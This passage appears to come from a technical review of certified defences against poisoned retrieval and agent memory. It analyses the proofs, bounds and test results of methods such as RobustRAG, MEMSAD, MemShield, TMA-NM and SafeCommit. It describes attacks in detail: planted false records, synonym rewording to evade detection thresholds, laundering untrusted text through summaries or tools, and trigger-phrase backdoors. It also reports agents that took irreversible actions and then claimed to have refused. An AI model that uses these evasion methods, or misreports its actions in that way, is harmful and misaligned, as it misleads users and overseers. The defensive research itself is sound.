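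The printed procedure can miss an attack when few passages produce answers. If only four genuine passages do, the malicious answer makes five, and a word needs to appear in only one of them to meet the 20% threshold. The attacker can therefore put "$50,000" or any other word on the list. The procedure misses this because it enumerates only words from genuine answers. It should refuse a certificate whenever the required count is no higher than the number of malicious answers. If the code behind the published figures also lacks this check, some of the questions counted as certified are not safe.

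### Adding up token probabilities

The keyword method loses information when answers are long, so for these Xiang and colleagues combine the predictions from each group while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each group separately, and RobustRAG adds them up for each token. If the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by more than a margin η, RobustRAG chooses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have written without any passages.

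Each group can add at most 1 to a token's total, so one malicious passage in its own group can change the lead between two tokens by at most 1. For short answers, η is zero, and a token is certain to win if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than t′, which is the same rule as for votes.

For long answers, the most robust version uses η = 4. With one malicious passage, RobustRAG always uses the leading token if it is ahead by more than 5. If the lead is more than 3 but at most 5, the attacker can choose between this token and the one the model would write without passages. If the lead is 3 or less, RobustRAG always uses the token the model would write without passages. The certification procedure follows both branches wherever the attacker has a choice and scores the worst of the resulting texts.

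The fallback works because a model can often continue a sentence sensibly without the retrieved passages. This makes long texts easier to certify, but it would not help with the company's spending limit, which was not in the model's training data.

### What RobustRAG achieved in 2024

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question from Google Search, put each passage in its own group, and certified against one malicious passage. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model of the time, on 100 questions per dataset. RealtimeQA asks about news events, and Natural Questions consists of real search queries.

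| Questions | How the groups are combined | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | token probabilities | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | token probabilities | 62% | 29% |

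Without a defence, Mistral-7B answered 69% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, so the keyword method did not reduce accuracy there. But only 38% of answers were provably safe, compared with 71% when the model chose from a list. Seeing the options makes a question easier, though clean accuracy differs by only ten points, so most of the gap comes from the difficulty of certifying free text.

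The true worst-case accuracy for short answers is probably higher than 38%. Under two known attacks, the undefended model gave the attacker's answer to 66% and 80% of the RealtimeQA questions. With the keyword method, both rates fell to 15%, and accuracy stayed at 72%. The best possible attack would leave accuracy between 38% and 72%.

A model graded the biographies out of 100. Without an attack, the undefended model scored 78, the version with η = 4 scored 63, and a version with η = 1 scored 71. The η = 4 version was certified to score at least 51 under attack. The certified score of 46 for η = 1 is only an estimate, because where an attacker could cause more than about a thousand different texts, Xiang and colleagues graded a random sample of 100, which may not have included the worst.

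Larger groups give the model more passages in each run, but leave fewer runs to outvote those that contain malicious passages. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss of accuracy that the token method caused on RealtimeQA, but also lowered certified accuracy. Certified accuracy also fell as the number of malicious passages rose, and reached zero at five out of ten.

These results assume that many passages can each answer the question independently. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, call this assumption unrealistic and also object to the computation required by a separate model call for each passage. The assumption is less likely to hold for an agent's memory, which may contain only one record of a fact, than for a web search that returns ten pages on the same event.

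### Choosing passages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers to select passages. The model first answers from each passage alone. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the method searches for the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The larger model then answers from all the passages in this set together, so it can combine details that a vote or a list of keywords would lose.

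If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are malicious, the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other contains exactly the genuine ones. The genuine passages are consistent with each other, and a malicious passage contradicts all of them. Any consistent set that includes a malicious passage can therefore contain only malicious passages, so it must be smaller than the genuine set.

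A second theorem allows the checker to make mistakes, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious. The chance of selecting a malicious passage then falls exponentially as the number of passages grows, but the checker also has to become more accurate. Its chance of reporting a false contradiction between two genuine answers must stay below 1/(2g), where g is the number of genuine passages. This limit is 5.6% for nine genuine passages and 0.6% for 80. The checker that Shen and colleagues use mislabels about 9% of the pairs in a standard test. This is not quite the same error, but it suggests that the theorem's condition may fail in practice, especially for large collections.

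The proof also assumes that mistakes on different pairs are independent, but an attacker can write one answer that misleads the checker every time, such as "$5,000 or $50,000", which does not contradict "$5,000".

For larger collections, Shen and colleagues use random samples, much as SMSR later did. Each sample contains two passages, and higher-ranked passages are more likely to be chosen. In their example, malicious passages carry 10% of the total weight, so a sample is clean, meaning it has no malicious passages, with probability 0.9², or 81%. They prove that the probability of fewer than half of 20 samples being clean is at most 2.1%. The exact binomial probability, calculated for this report, is about 0.2%, even if an even split counts as a failure. The risk is much lower than in SMSR, partly because each sample has two entries instead of five.

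The experimental results were less favourable. With Mistral-7B and 50 passages, a top-ranked malicious passage carried about 10% of the weight, as in the example, yet it got into the final selection for 61% of RealtimeQA questions. This is probably because only 26% of the passages contained the correct answer, so many clean samples led to "I don't know". The method discards such replies before it looks for agreement, which left the malicious answer with far fewer competing answers than the formula assumes. Questions with so few informative passages are also the most exposed to the gap in RobustRAG's keyword procedure.

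When Shen and colleagues used a malicious passage with an instruction to answer in the form "A or B", the defense selected that passage for 72% of questions. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually gave the single answer that the genuine passages supported.

In tests, ReliabilityRAG, which selects passages, performed better than RobustRAG, which combines keywords. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, ReliabilityRAG answered 76% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 71% for RobustRAG and 77% for the undefended model. When the top-ranked passage contained malicious instructions, ReliabilityRAG answered 70% correctly, RobustRAG 68% and the undefended model 49%. On biography writing without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG 61.

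Favoring high-ranked passages makes sense for web search, where getting a page to the top is hard. In an agent's memory, rank usually reflects only similarity to the question, so an attacker can raise an entry's rank by wording it to match the question. The method would need another sign of reliability, such as who wrote the entry.

### Certificates about embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passage embeddings instead of generating a separate answer for each group. It forms every subset of a given size from the retrieved passages and joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector. It then finds the subset whose vector is closest to a majority of the vectors, and gives the model a weighted average of that subset's embeddings.

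This requires more than half of the subsets to be clean. Eight passages give 56 subsets of three. One malicious passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, which is too few for the guarantee. Tan and colleagues say that 20% of the eight passages are poisoned in their main tests, which is between one and two passages.

The certificate limits the angle by which malicious passages can turn the combined embedding, but not what the model then answers. The bounds are also large. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under one common attack, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and for another model and dataset it reached 134 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so such bounds allow almost any change of meaning. Even a small bound might not protect the spending limit, since two sentences that differ only in whether they say "$5,000" or "$50,000"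 can have very similar embeddings.

PRA-RAG performed better in tests than its certificate suggests. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9% against RobustRAG's keyword method, while accuracy under attack was 62% for PRA-RAG and 66% for the keyword method. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, PRA-RAG reduced attack success to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but it answered only 37% of questions correctly, compared with 56%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 26.

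*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the encoder, to find and remove outlier passages. It runs the encoder on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and discards passages that lie far from the majority. At most half of the passages go on to the model that answers.

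The theorem guarantees that no malicious passage remains if malicious passages are in the minority, the genuine ones lie close together, and every malicious passage lies far from every genuine one. The last condition restricts what the attacker writes, so the guarantee does not hold for arbitrary text. An operator cannot check that condition without already knowing which passages are malicious.

The requirement that genuine passages lie close together is also hard to meet. After the method subtracts the average, the vectors for all ten passages add up to zero. With one malicious passage, the average of the nine genuine vectors is therefore a ninth as long as the malicious vector. By our calculation from the theorem's conditions, the distance between any two genuine vectors must be less than about 9% of the malicious vector's length. Passages from different web pages are unlikely to be that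 similar.

RAGSentinel nevertheless did well in tests with one malicious passage in ten. On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the attack success rate from 38% to 3%, compared with 6% for RobustRAG. Both answered 68% of questions correctly under attack. With four malicious passages, the attack succeeded more often than the model answered correctly, even though most passages were still genuine. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but could not query the encoder. In practice, attackers may be able to query it, because the default encoder is publicly available.

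For a claim about the answer itself that holds for any text, RobustRAG's approach remains the better starting point.

### Can an attacker plant an entry in every group?

RobustRAG's proof begins after retrieval, so it does not depend on how or when malicious passages entered the document collection. Like SMSR's proof, it requires only a limit on how many of them reach the pool. Sharma argues that RobustRAG's guarantee does not carry over to a live memory, partly because RobustRAG assumes a fixed collection, but the proof does not rely on that assumption.

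Sharma also argues that a persistent attacker can plant entries in every group, which would defeat the vote. But with a pool of 20 split into four groups of five, this takes at least four malicious entries, and SMSR's own bound for four is 86%. Sharma compares RobustRAG under an unlimited attacker with SMSR under a limited one.

A fair comparison gives both designs the same pool and attacker. Suppose SMSR kept its tags and judge but, for each question, shuffled the 20 entries into four groups of five instead of drawing five independent samples. The agent returns an answer only if more than half of the runs have the same label, which takes at least three of the four groups. As in SMSR's proof, every contaminated run gives the malicious answer and no clean run does. The table shows the highest probability of a malicious majority. The figures for five samples and up to three malicious entries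 are Sharma's, and the rest are calculated here.

| Malicious entries in the pool | Four disjoint groups | Four independent samples | Five independent samples (SMSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 23.8% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 43.9% | 47.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 68.4% | 86.0% |

One or two malicious entries can contaminate at most two groups, so they cannot produce a malicious majority. Three entries succeed only if they all land in different groups. Wherever the first one lands, 15 of the remaining 19 places are in other groups. If the second lands in one of these, 10 of the remaining 18 places are in groups that are still clean. The probability that all three land in different groups is therefore 15/19 × 10/18, or 43.9%.

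Part of the improvement over SMSR comes from using four runs, since an attacker is less likely to win three votes out of four than three out of five. With three malicious entries, this explains most of the difference. Disjoint groups matter most against one or two malicious entries, where they eliminate a small or moderate risk. Against four entries, they do slightly worse than four independent samples. The average number of contaminated runs is the same in both designs, but it varies less with disjoint groups, which helps the defender only while the average is low.

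The zeros also hold over any number of questions, as long as no more malicious entries reach the pool, whereas SMSR's risk grows with each question.

The advantage is greatest for a new agent with a small memory. With ten genuine entries and one malicious one, SMSR's bound is 41.5%. Splitting the 11 entries into groups of five, five and one would make a malicious majority impossible, because the malicious entry could contaminate only one of the three groups. Neither Sharma nor Xiang and colleagues tested this combination.

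More generally, the attacker cannot get a majority if the number of malicious entries is at most half the number of groups. Ten groups of two would withstand five malicious entries, but would require ten model calls per question, each with only two entries. The correct answer also needs a majority. If only one record states the true spending limit, only one group can contain it, so the correct answer cannot win unless the model already knows it.

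### Ties and ranks

A vote among four groups can split evenly, so the attacker's zero success rate with two malicious entries depends on requiring a strict majority. The two entries fall into different groups 78.9% of the time, producing two malicious votes. Under SMSR's published rule, the malicious answer then wins if one clean run is labelled "correct" and the other "neither", and ties if the clean runs agree. An attacker who wins ties could succeed 78.9% of the time, slightly more than the 74.0% for five independent samples under the same rule. A single malicious entry still cannot win, because at least two of the three clean runs must have the same label.

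Under the strict-majority rule, the agent declines to answer in all these cases. Two malicious entries can therefore block an answer at least 78.9% of the time, though they can never make the agent give the false one. Using five groups of four would prevent an even split between two labels, but three malicious entries would then have a 56.1% chance of making the agent give the false answer.

The figure of 43.9% for three entries also assumes that passages are assigned to groups at random. RobustRAG groups them by rank instead, so with groups of five, ranks 1 to 5 form the first group and ranks 6 to 10 the second. Three near-identical malicious entries would probably rank next to each other and contaminate only one or two groups. A more careful attacker could word the entries to match the question to different degrees, aiming for ranks 1, 6 and 11, and the attack would succeed every time if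 they landed there.

Xiang and colleagues account for this in their certificates by checking every combination of ranks the malicious passages could have. They have to repeat the whole calculation for each combination because an inserted passage pushes down the passages below it, changing which of them share a group. Shuffling removes the attacker's influence over the groups only if the system uses fresh, unpredictable random numbers for every question. If it assigned each entry to a permanent group by a public hash of its text, an attacker could keep rewording an entry until it fell into the group they wanted.

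## Guarantees when a memory is written: anomaly detection and origin tracking

SMSR and RobustRAG let some malicious entries reach the model, but limit how many runs those entries can spoil. A defence can instead refuse to store an entry, or record where it came from and restrict what the agent may do in response to it. Neither method needs random samples or a vote. However, the resulting guarantees cover different events from SMSR's and are easy to overinterpret.

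### How MEMSAD scores a new entry

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, starts from the fact that a false entry does no harm unless the agent retrieves it. The attacker must therefore make the entry similar to a question that a victim will ask, and unusual similarity to users' questions may give it away. MEMSAD keeps a list H of recent questions. When the agent is about to store an entry c, MEMSAD computes the entry's highest cosine similarity to any question on the list:

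s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)) over all q in H,

where E turns a text into its embedding. MEMSAD computes the same score for a reference set of genuine entries, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, and rejects the new entry if

s(c) > μ + κσ.

Gowda mostly uses κ = 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine entries have an average score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.03. MEMSAD then rejects anything above 0.46. It would reject a false policy that opens by repeating the question "How much can I spend without approval?", which might score 0.60, but accept one worded like any other company record, which might score 0.44.

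Gowda's main tests use a version that averages this score with the entry's mean similarity to all the questions on the list, so that it can also catch entries aimed at many questions.

### What the MEMSAD certificate covers

The lemma behind the certificate guarantees that MEMSAD rejects an entry if its similarity to the victim's question exceeds that of the closest genuine entry in the reference set by more than κσ + η, where η allows for error in setting the threshold. In the example, κσ is 0.06, so with η = 0.02 the gap must exceed 0.08. This guarantee is narrower than Gowda's description of the certificate as holding whatever strategy the attacker uses.

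The certificate thus covers only entries that match a question much better than any genuine entry does. The genuine record of the $5,000 limit and the false record of a $50,000 limit match the colleague's question about equally well, so the gap is close to zero and the certificate provides no guarantee.

A large gap is not always enough either. The victim's question must be on the list of recent questions and fairly typical of them. Gowda notes that an attacker's accomplice could break this condition by asking strange questions. The proof also assumes that some genuine entry is close to the victim's question. If the memory holds nothing on the subject, its closest entry might have a similarity of only 0.20. A false entry with a similarity of 0.44 would then have a gap of 0.24, three times what the lemma requires, but it would be below the threshold of 0.46, so MEMSAD would store it. The lemma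 therefore needs a further condition, because it fails on exactly those questions where no genuine record would contradict the false one.

Gowda's main theorem concerns an attacker who gradually moves an entry's embedding to lower its score. When the victim's question is the closest one on the list, the basic MEMSAD score equals the similarity that decides retrieval, so any movement that lowers one lowers the other equally. For the averaged score, this holds only roughly and under another assumption. But the attacker only needs enough similarity to place the entry among the few that the agent retrieves. If the best genuine entry has a similarity of 0.42, a false entry at 0.45 ranks first and still passes the check.

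Attackers write text rather than embeddings, and Gowda treats changes of wording as a loophole that the theorem does not cover. Replacing a word with a synonym moves the embedding by at most about 0.004, so five replacements lower the score by no more than 0.02. However, the basic score still equals the retrieval similarity after such a change. Synonyms help the attacker because an entry just above the threshold can slip below it without losing its place in the search results. The certificate applies to any wording that leaves the required gap, but it does not rule out the attacker finding one that doesn't.

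### Attacks that MEMSAD missed

Gowda tested MEMSAD on a store of 1,000 invented entries. It rejected 40% of the entries from MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, and 20% of those from InjecMEM, which needs only one interaction with the agent. It rejected none from AgentPoison, whose entries are designed to be retrieved when a question contains a secret trigger phrase. MEMSAD caught all the AgentPoison entries when Gowda calibrated it on questions that contained the trigger, but a defender would not normally know the phrase.

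Gowda then simulated an attacker who knew the threshold and replaced four or five words per entry with synonyms. In one set of results, 80% to 100% of the entries evaded MEMSAD, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. In another set, MEMSAD still caught 80% of the reworded MINJA entries and, when the trigger was known, all of the reworded AgentPoison entries. The results may differ because the number of planted entries and the calibration varied between experiments, but they don't establish a single evasion rate. The original MEMSAD caught none of the reworded InjecMEM entries, while an extended version that also compares letter patterns caught 40%.

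A combination of MEMSAD with two other filters caught every attack. One of these filters checks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the agent works into the text of each entry it stores. The perfect result against MINJA must depend on this check, because MEMSAD alone caught only 40% of MINJA's entries in the same comparison and the third filter caught 7%. But MINJA could get around the check in practice, because an agent that stores MINJA's entries itself may give them the watermark too. Gowda credits MEMSAD with the result instead, because of this weakness in the watermark check.

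MEMSAD is also sensitive to how its threshold is set. In the main tests, it rejected no genuine entries. When Gowda calibrated the threshold on questions unrelated to the agent's work, MEMSAD rejected more than 95% of genuine entries, because ordinary entries then seemed abnormally relevant. Lowering κ to 1 stopped poisoned entries from spreading among 20 simulated agents with a shared memory, while κ = 2 did not slow the spread. But in a smaller store, MEMSAD rejected one genuine entry in ten at κ = 1.

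### MemShield and the limit on false alarms

Deshmukh and Das presented MemShield at a workshop on failures of AI agents at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. MemShield checks memory entries when the agent retrieves them, but it relies on the writer, time and context that the agent recorded when it stored each one. In the developers' example, an agent retrieves four entries to answer whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. Three came from one account within four seconds, in the same session. MemShield calculates the share of entry pairs that are close in time (0.5), how far the writers overlap (0.5) and the share of entries with a common context (0.75). It combines these into a score of 0.91, above its limit of 0.78, and flags the batch without reading the text.

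If this check finds nothing, a judge model estimates for each entry the probability that it is malicious. MemShield flags the batch if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, which it sets by conformal calibration on N batches known to be clean. A new clean batch from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, which leads to the guarantee

Pr[the judge flags a clean batch] ≤ α + 1/(N + 1).

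With α = 5% and N = 30, the limit on false alarms is 8.2%. It does not limit missed attacks, so a judge that never flags anything would satisfy it. The model Mistral-7B came close to this. It rated almost every entry as malicious, so the calibration raised the threshold to its maximum and the judge caught no attacks.

The guarantee also excludes false alarms from the metadata check, which flags about 5% of clean batches. If this is added to the guarantee's 8.2% bound, the whole system could flag roughly 13% of clean batches. Deshmukh and Das measured an average of 9.6% across 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. This exceeds the 8.2% bound, although their abstract describes the results as within it.

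Detection was much better than the guarantee requires. MemShield caught 99% of coordinated attacks, and the metadata check alone matched that rate. The rate fell to 73% when the attacker used a different account for each entry, and to 47% when the attacker hid all three signals. MemShield caught 73% of attacks with two malicious entries in the batch and all of those with four or more. It is not designed to catch a single malicious entry, which leaves no pattern to detect, so it would complement SMSR, whose bound is useful mainly against one entry.

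### Why reading the text is not enough

Sharma's Theorem 1 covers any deterministic filter that uses an entry's content and the question to decide whether the model may read the entry. According to Sharma, an attacker who adapts to the filter can always find a malicious entry that passes, so no such filter can have a useful worst-case certificate. The proof assumes that for any question there is fluent text whose embedding is as close to the question's as the attacker likes. The attacker adds a false claim to a long text of this kind, which hardly changes the embedding because the claim is such a small part of the text.

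The assumption is plausible for ordinary levels of similarity. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports an experiment in which false memories gained about 0.32 in similarity just from being phrased like the expected question.

As worded, however, the theorem is false, because a filter that rejects every entry is deterministic, judges only content, and lets no malicious entry through. The proof shows that the attacker's entry is similar enough to the question, but a filter can still reject it for other reasons, and MEMSAD even rejects entries for being too similar.

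The theorem requires that useful entries pass the filter, and with that condition it has a simpler proof. Suppose the company raises the limit, and the filter accepts the record "The approval limit is now $50,000." If the limit is still $5,000, the same sentence is false. A filter that sees only this sentence and the question must treat the sentence the same way in both cases, so if it accepts every true update the company might make, it also accepts the false one. This proof needs no assumption about embeddings, and it also covers randomized filters, since they would accept the sentence with the same probability in both cases. Comparing the sentence with older records does not solve the problem, because a true update also contradicts the old record.

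Karunanidhi's experiment is a practical example of this. It added 360 plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, three for each of 120 questions. One said that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the correct number was 20. A four-stage filter that had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360. Although the false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. In one of Gowda's tests, GPT-4o-mini recognised every poisoned entry, but those entries contained phrases such as "override all safety checks".

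MEMSAD's certificate is consistent with the corrected theorem because it covers only a certain group of entries, which MEMSAD is sure to reject. Under the theorem, some harmful entry will pass, and the attacker is free to choose one outside that group.

The theorem does not apply to SMSR's random sampling, because the sampling does not judge content and relies on a limit on the number of malicious entries. RobustRAG also certifies answers without evidence of origin from the time of writing, if few enough malicious passages reach the pool. Sharma's conclusion from the theorem that a certified defence needs such evidence is therefore too strong, although the evidence does provide information that the text alone cannot.

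### How an untrusted origin disappears

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways that text from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy, a process it calls laundering. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, so that the summary reads like the agent's own conclusion. A trusted tool may return outside text, as when a company's search tool quotes a customer's email. Or one person may write several outside texts that repeat a claim, so that the claim appears to have independent support.

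Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often summaries have this effect. They had six open models condense what an agent had seen into short memories, without asking the models to track sources. In scenarios based on banking, travel and office tasks, at least 96% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. Summarizing sometimes removed the obviously malicious wording, so a filter that read the memory afterwards had less to detect.

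### Authority that follows the source

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, relies on a monitor, a program outside the language model that labels each entry when the agent stores it. The label records whether the text came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. It depends on the channel through which the text arrived and never on what the text says about itself. Anything derived from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one. Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to each claim in a memory that might support an action:

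authority of the claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it.

The rule also applies to tools. If the agent passes untrusted text to a trusted tool, the output counts as untrusted.

Suppose an email says that a supplier has a new bank account, and the agent saves this in a note. Weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier. Before the payment goes out, the monitor traces the account number to the email and blocks the payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm the number, for example the supplier register and the bank, or the user approves the payment. Ten more emails with the same number would make no difference. An approval works only once and only for the exact account and amount, so an attacker cannot reuse it.

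The origin label serves a different purpose from SMSR's cryptographic tag, which shows that a record has not changed since the agent stored it. An agent could use both and have the tag protect the label too.

### What the model checker verified

Louck described a simplified agent in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used the model checker TLC to examine every state the agent could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, a requirement of two confirmations, and 3,270 reachable states. In none of these states did an untrusted entry cause an action without the confirmations or the user's approval. When Louck replaced the origin labels with a rule based on the text or on a record of how it was derived, TLC found a three-step attack: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, and act on it.

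To extend the result to larger memories, Louck formulated an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. TLC confirmed the invariant for the small model, and Louck argued by hand that it also holds for any number of entries and sessions. The argument is short because the monitor permits an action exactly when the security property allows it, so it remains only to show that no other step, such as paraphrasing, can change a label.

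Louck also states that every defence based on content or recorded derivation is insecure. This has the same flaw as Sharma's theorem, since a monitor that refused every action would be secure whatever it based its decisions on. Finding an attack on one rule with TLC also doesn't show that every rule of that type is insecure.

The proof assumes correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will still label its output as trusted. The second confirmation is meant to guard against this. In Louck's tests, one compromised source was not enough to get an attack through, but with two independent compromised sources, 67% of attacks got through. In a memory that many people share, the label would also have to identify the user. Otherwise the remark about the $50,000 limit in March would count as coming from a trusted user.

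The monitor must also trace the account number or other critical value to the memory that supplied it. One of Louck's studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The monitor can also fail to trace a value that the model assembles from several fragments.

The table shows how often the attacker's action went through in tests with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

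| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking how entries were derived | 0% | 47% |
| Controls within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The rival defences are Louck's own simplified versions of each approach. The controls that work within one session rely on memory being clean, so they could not have stopped any of these attacks. The zeros for TMA-NM mainly confirm that the program follows its rule. A test with Mem0, a memory system in commercial use, is more informative because Mem0 rewrites entries when it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, which keeps its labels in a separate record that Mem0 cannot alter. Xu and colleagues likewise saw no unauthorised high-risk action get past their monitor, as long as its labels were intact.

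### Permission to act and the truth of an answer

These results count payments, changed settings, messages and similar actions. If the colleague only asks what her limit is, the monitor has no action to block. The agent may answer $50,000 based on a stranger's email, and she may then place the order herself. Louck reports that false answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM, and suggests only that the agent show where the information came from. SMSR's certificate limits how often the agent states the false figure but does not check the agent's actions.

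A false memory can also change an action without supplying any of its details. Suppose the colleague tells the agent to place a $30,000 order, and to ask the finance chief first if that is over her limit. The agent reads the false limit in its memory, sees no need to ask and places the order. A monitor that traces only the supplier and the amount finds nothing untrusted, because both came from the colleague. To prevent this, the monitor would also have to require a trusted source for the decision to skip approval.

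Trust labels can make false answers less likely, but they can also block true ones. Karunanidhi ranked memories by similarity plus a bonus for trusted sources. The default bonus was too small to offset the attacker's advantage in similarity. A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the agent no longer retrieved any of them, and accuracy was 4%.

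*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and caps how much a source's statements count based on its trust level. In simulations, 50 false statements from a channel with a trust level of 0.2 never outweighed four trusted ones, but they always did when the attacker passed them through a trusted tool. Tracking each statement's origin would prevent this, but Singh leaves that to future work.

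Singh's formula has another weakness, which the simulations did not test. If a fact has two possible values, a statement from a source with a trust level below 0.5 counts as evidence against its own claim, so an attacker could make the true value seem false by repeating it. Suppose the two values start out equally likely, and four trusted statements, each with a reliability of 0.9, support the $5,000 limit. The odds in its favour are then 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each repetition of "$5,000" from a source with a trust level of 0.2 divides the odds by four, so after seven repetitions $50,000 is the more likely value. Ignoring statements from sources with a trust level below 0.5 would prevent this.

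## SafeCommit: certifying an action before it is taken

An employee who is told the wrong spending limit can still check with someone else before placing an order, but it is too late to check once an agent has deleted a folder or emailed a file to a stranger. *PROVISO* (2026), a method for choosing agents' actions, therefore makes the decision just before the agent passes an action to the program that carries it out.

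A limit on malicious answers does not cover this kind of harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A judge that read only the final reply could label it harmless. SMSR's vote would also come too late if the agent could use its tools during the five runs, because one contaminated run could send the email before the other four finished.

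Origin labels restrict actions, but a record from a trusted source may be out of date. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, August 2026) checks whether an action would still be safe if the memory were wrong because of an attack or its age.

### The folder and the recipient

SafeCommit lists plausible states of the world and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. In the example that Akewar and Ranjan give, a user asks an agent to remove temporary files and send a note that the job is done. The agent's memory describes a certain folder as disposable and a certain address as the approved recipient. A directory listing shows recent files in the folder, but not whether its path has become a link to somewhere else. The recipient record has no recent evidence of its origin. SafeCommit might list three states:

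- The folder is still temporary and the recipient is valid, so both actions are safe.
- The path now leads to shared results, so deletion is unsafe, but sending the note is safe.
- The recipient record is outdated or an attacker planted it, so sending the note is unsafe.

An agent that acted on the first state alone would delete the folder and send the note. SafeCommit blocks both actions because deletion is unsafe in the second state and sending is unsafe in the third. It then looks for a harmless check that could eliminate a blocking state, and favors the one that should eliminate the most blocking states for the resources it uses. Here it could check who owns the folder and look the recipient up in a directory. Asking the user "Are you sure?" might not settle either question. If no check is worthwhile, the system waits for new evidence, asks a person or declines to act.

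The example leaves out a fourth state, in which the path leads to shared results and the recipient record is also false. Suppose this is the true state, and the third state assumes that the folder is still temporary. The ownership check then eliminates the first and third states. Only the second remains, in which the recipient is valid, so SafeCommit approves the email to the attacker. The list must therefore include combinations of errors. It can stay manageable because the system can merge states in which the same actions are safe. With two possible actions, there are at most four such groups.

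### Why the risk is at most α + β

If SafeCommit kept every conceivable state, it would block almost everything, so it discards the least plausible ones. Each state gets a score that rises if it relies on old or doubtful sources, contradicts other records or current tool results, or conflicts with policy. Conformal calibration sets the cut-off, using past cases in which somebody has established the true state. With n such cases, the cut-off is the r-th smallest of the true states' scores, where

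r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 2,000 cases and α = 5%, r is 1,901. By the same ranking argument as for MemShield, the true state of a new case from the same distribution stays on the list with probability at least 1,901/2,001, or 95%. With fewer than 19 cases, r would exceed n, and the system would have to keep every state to guarantee 95%. The published formula uses the highest of the n scores in that situation, which guarantees only 10/11, or 91%, with ten cases.

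Now suppose SafeCommit approves an unsafe action. The action was safe in every state left on the list, so the true state cannot have been among them. Either the system never listed the true state, which has probability β, or it listed the true state and then discarded it, which has probability of at most α in the remaining cases. Therefore

Pr[unsafe action] ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

If α is 5% and the system fails to list the true state in 2% of cases (β), the risk is at most 6.9%, or 7% by the simpler formula. Calibration cannot reduce β, because no cut-off can restore a state that the system did not list.

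The proof also assumes correct rules about which actions are safe in which state. If a rule wrongly allowed the agent to delete shared folders, SafeCommit would approve the deletion even if the true state were on its list.

SafeCommit also assumes that the list still has a 95% chance of containing the true state when the agent acts. This holds if checks only remove false states, but the published algorithm rebuilds the list from new scores after every check, and each rebuild could leave out the true state. Two checks produce three lists. Calibrating each list separately would guarantee only that the chance of at least one list omitting the true state is at most 15%, a limit calculated here by adding the three 5% risks.

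### Results from a simulator

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a controlled simulator, without a language model agent. Each episode had three to six plausible states, three possible actions and checks that always returned the truth. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in an unsafe action when α was 5%, averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment.

| Method | All episodes | Outdated records | Conflicting records | Poisoned records | Changed permissions |
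|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest state | 41.2% | 24.1% | 25.5% | 62.5% | 51.3% |
| Check one random state, then act | 4.8% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from doing any check, since checking one randomly chosen state lowers the overall rate from 41.2% to 4.8%. SafeCommit's choice of checks helps most when records conflict, because a random check may be unrelated to the conflict.

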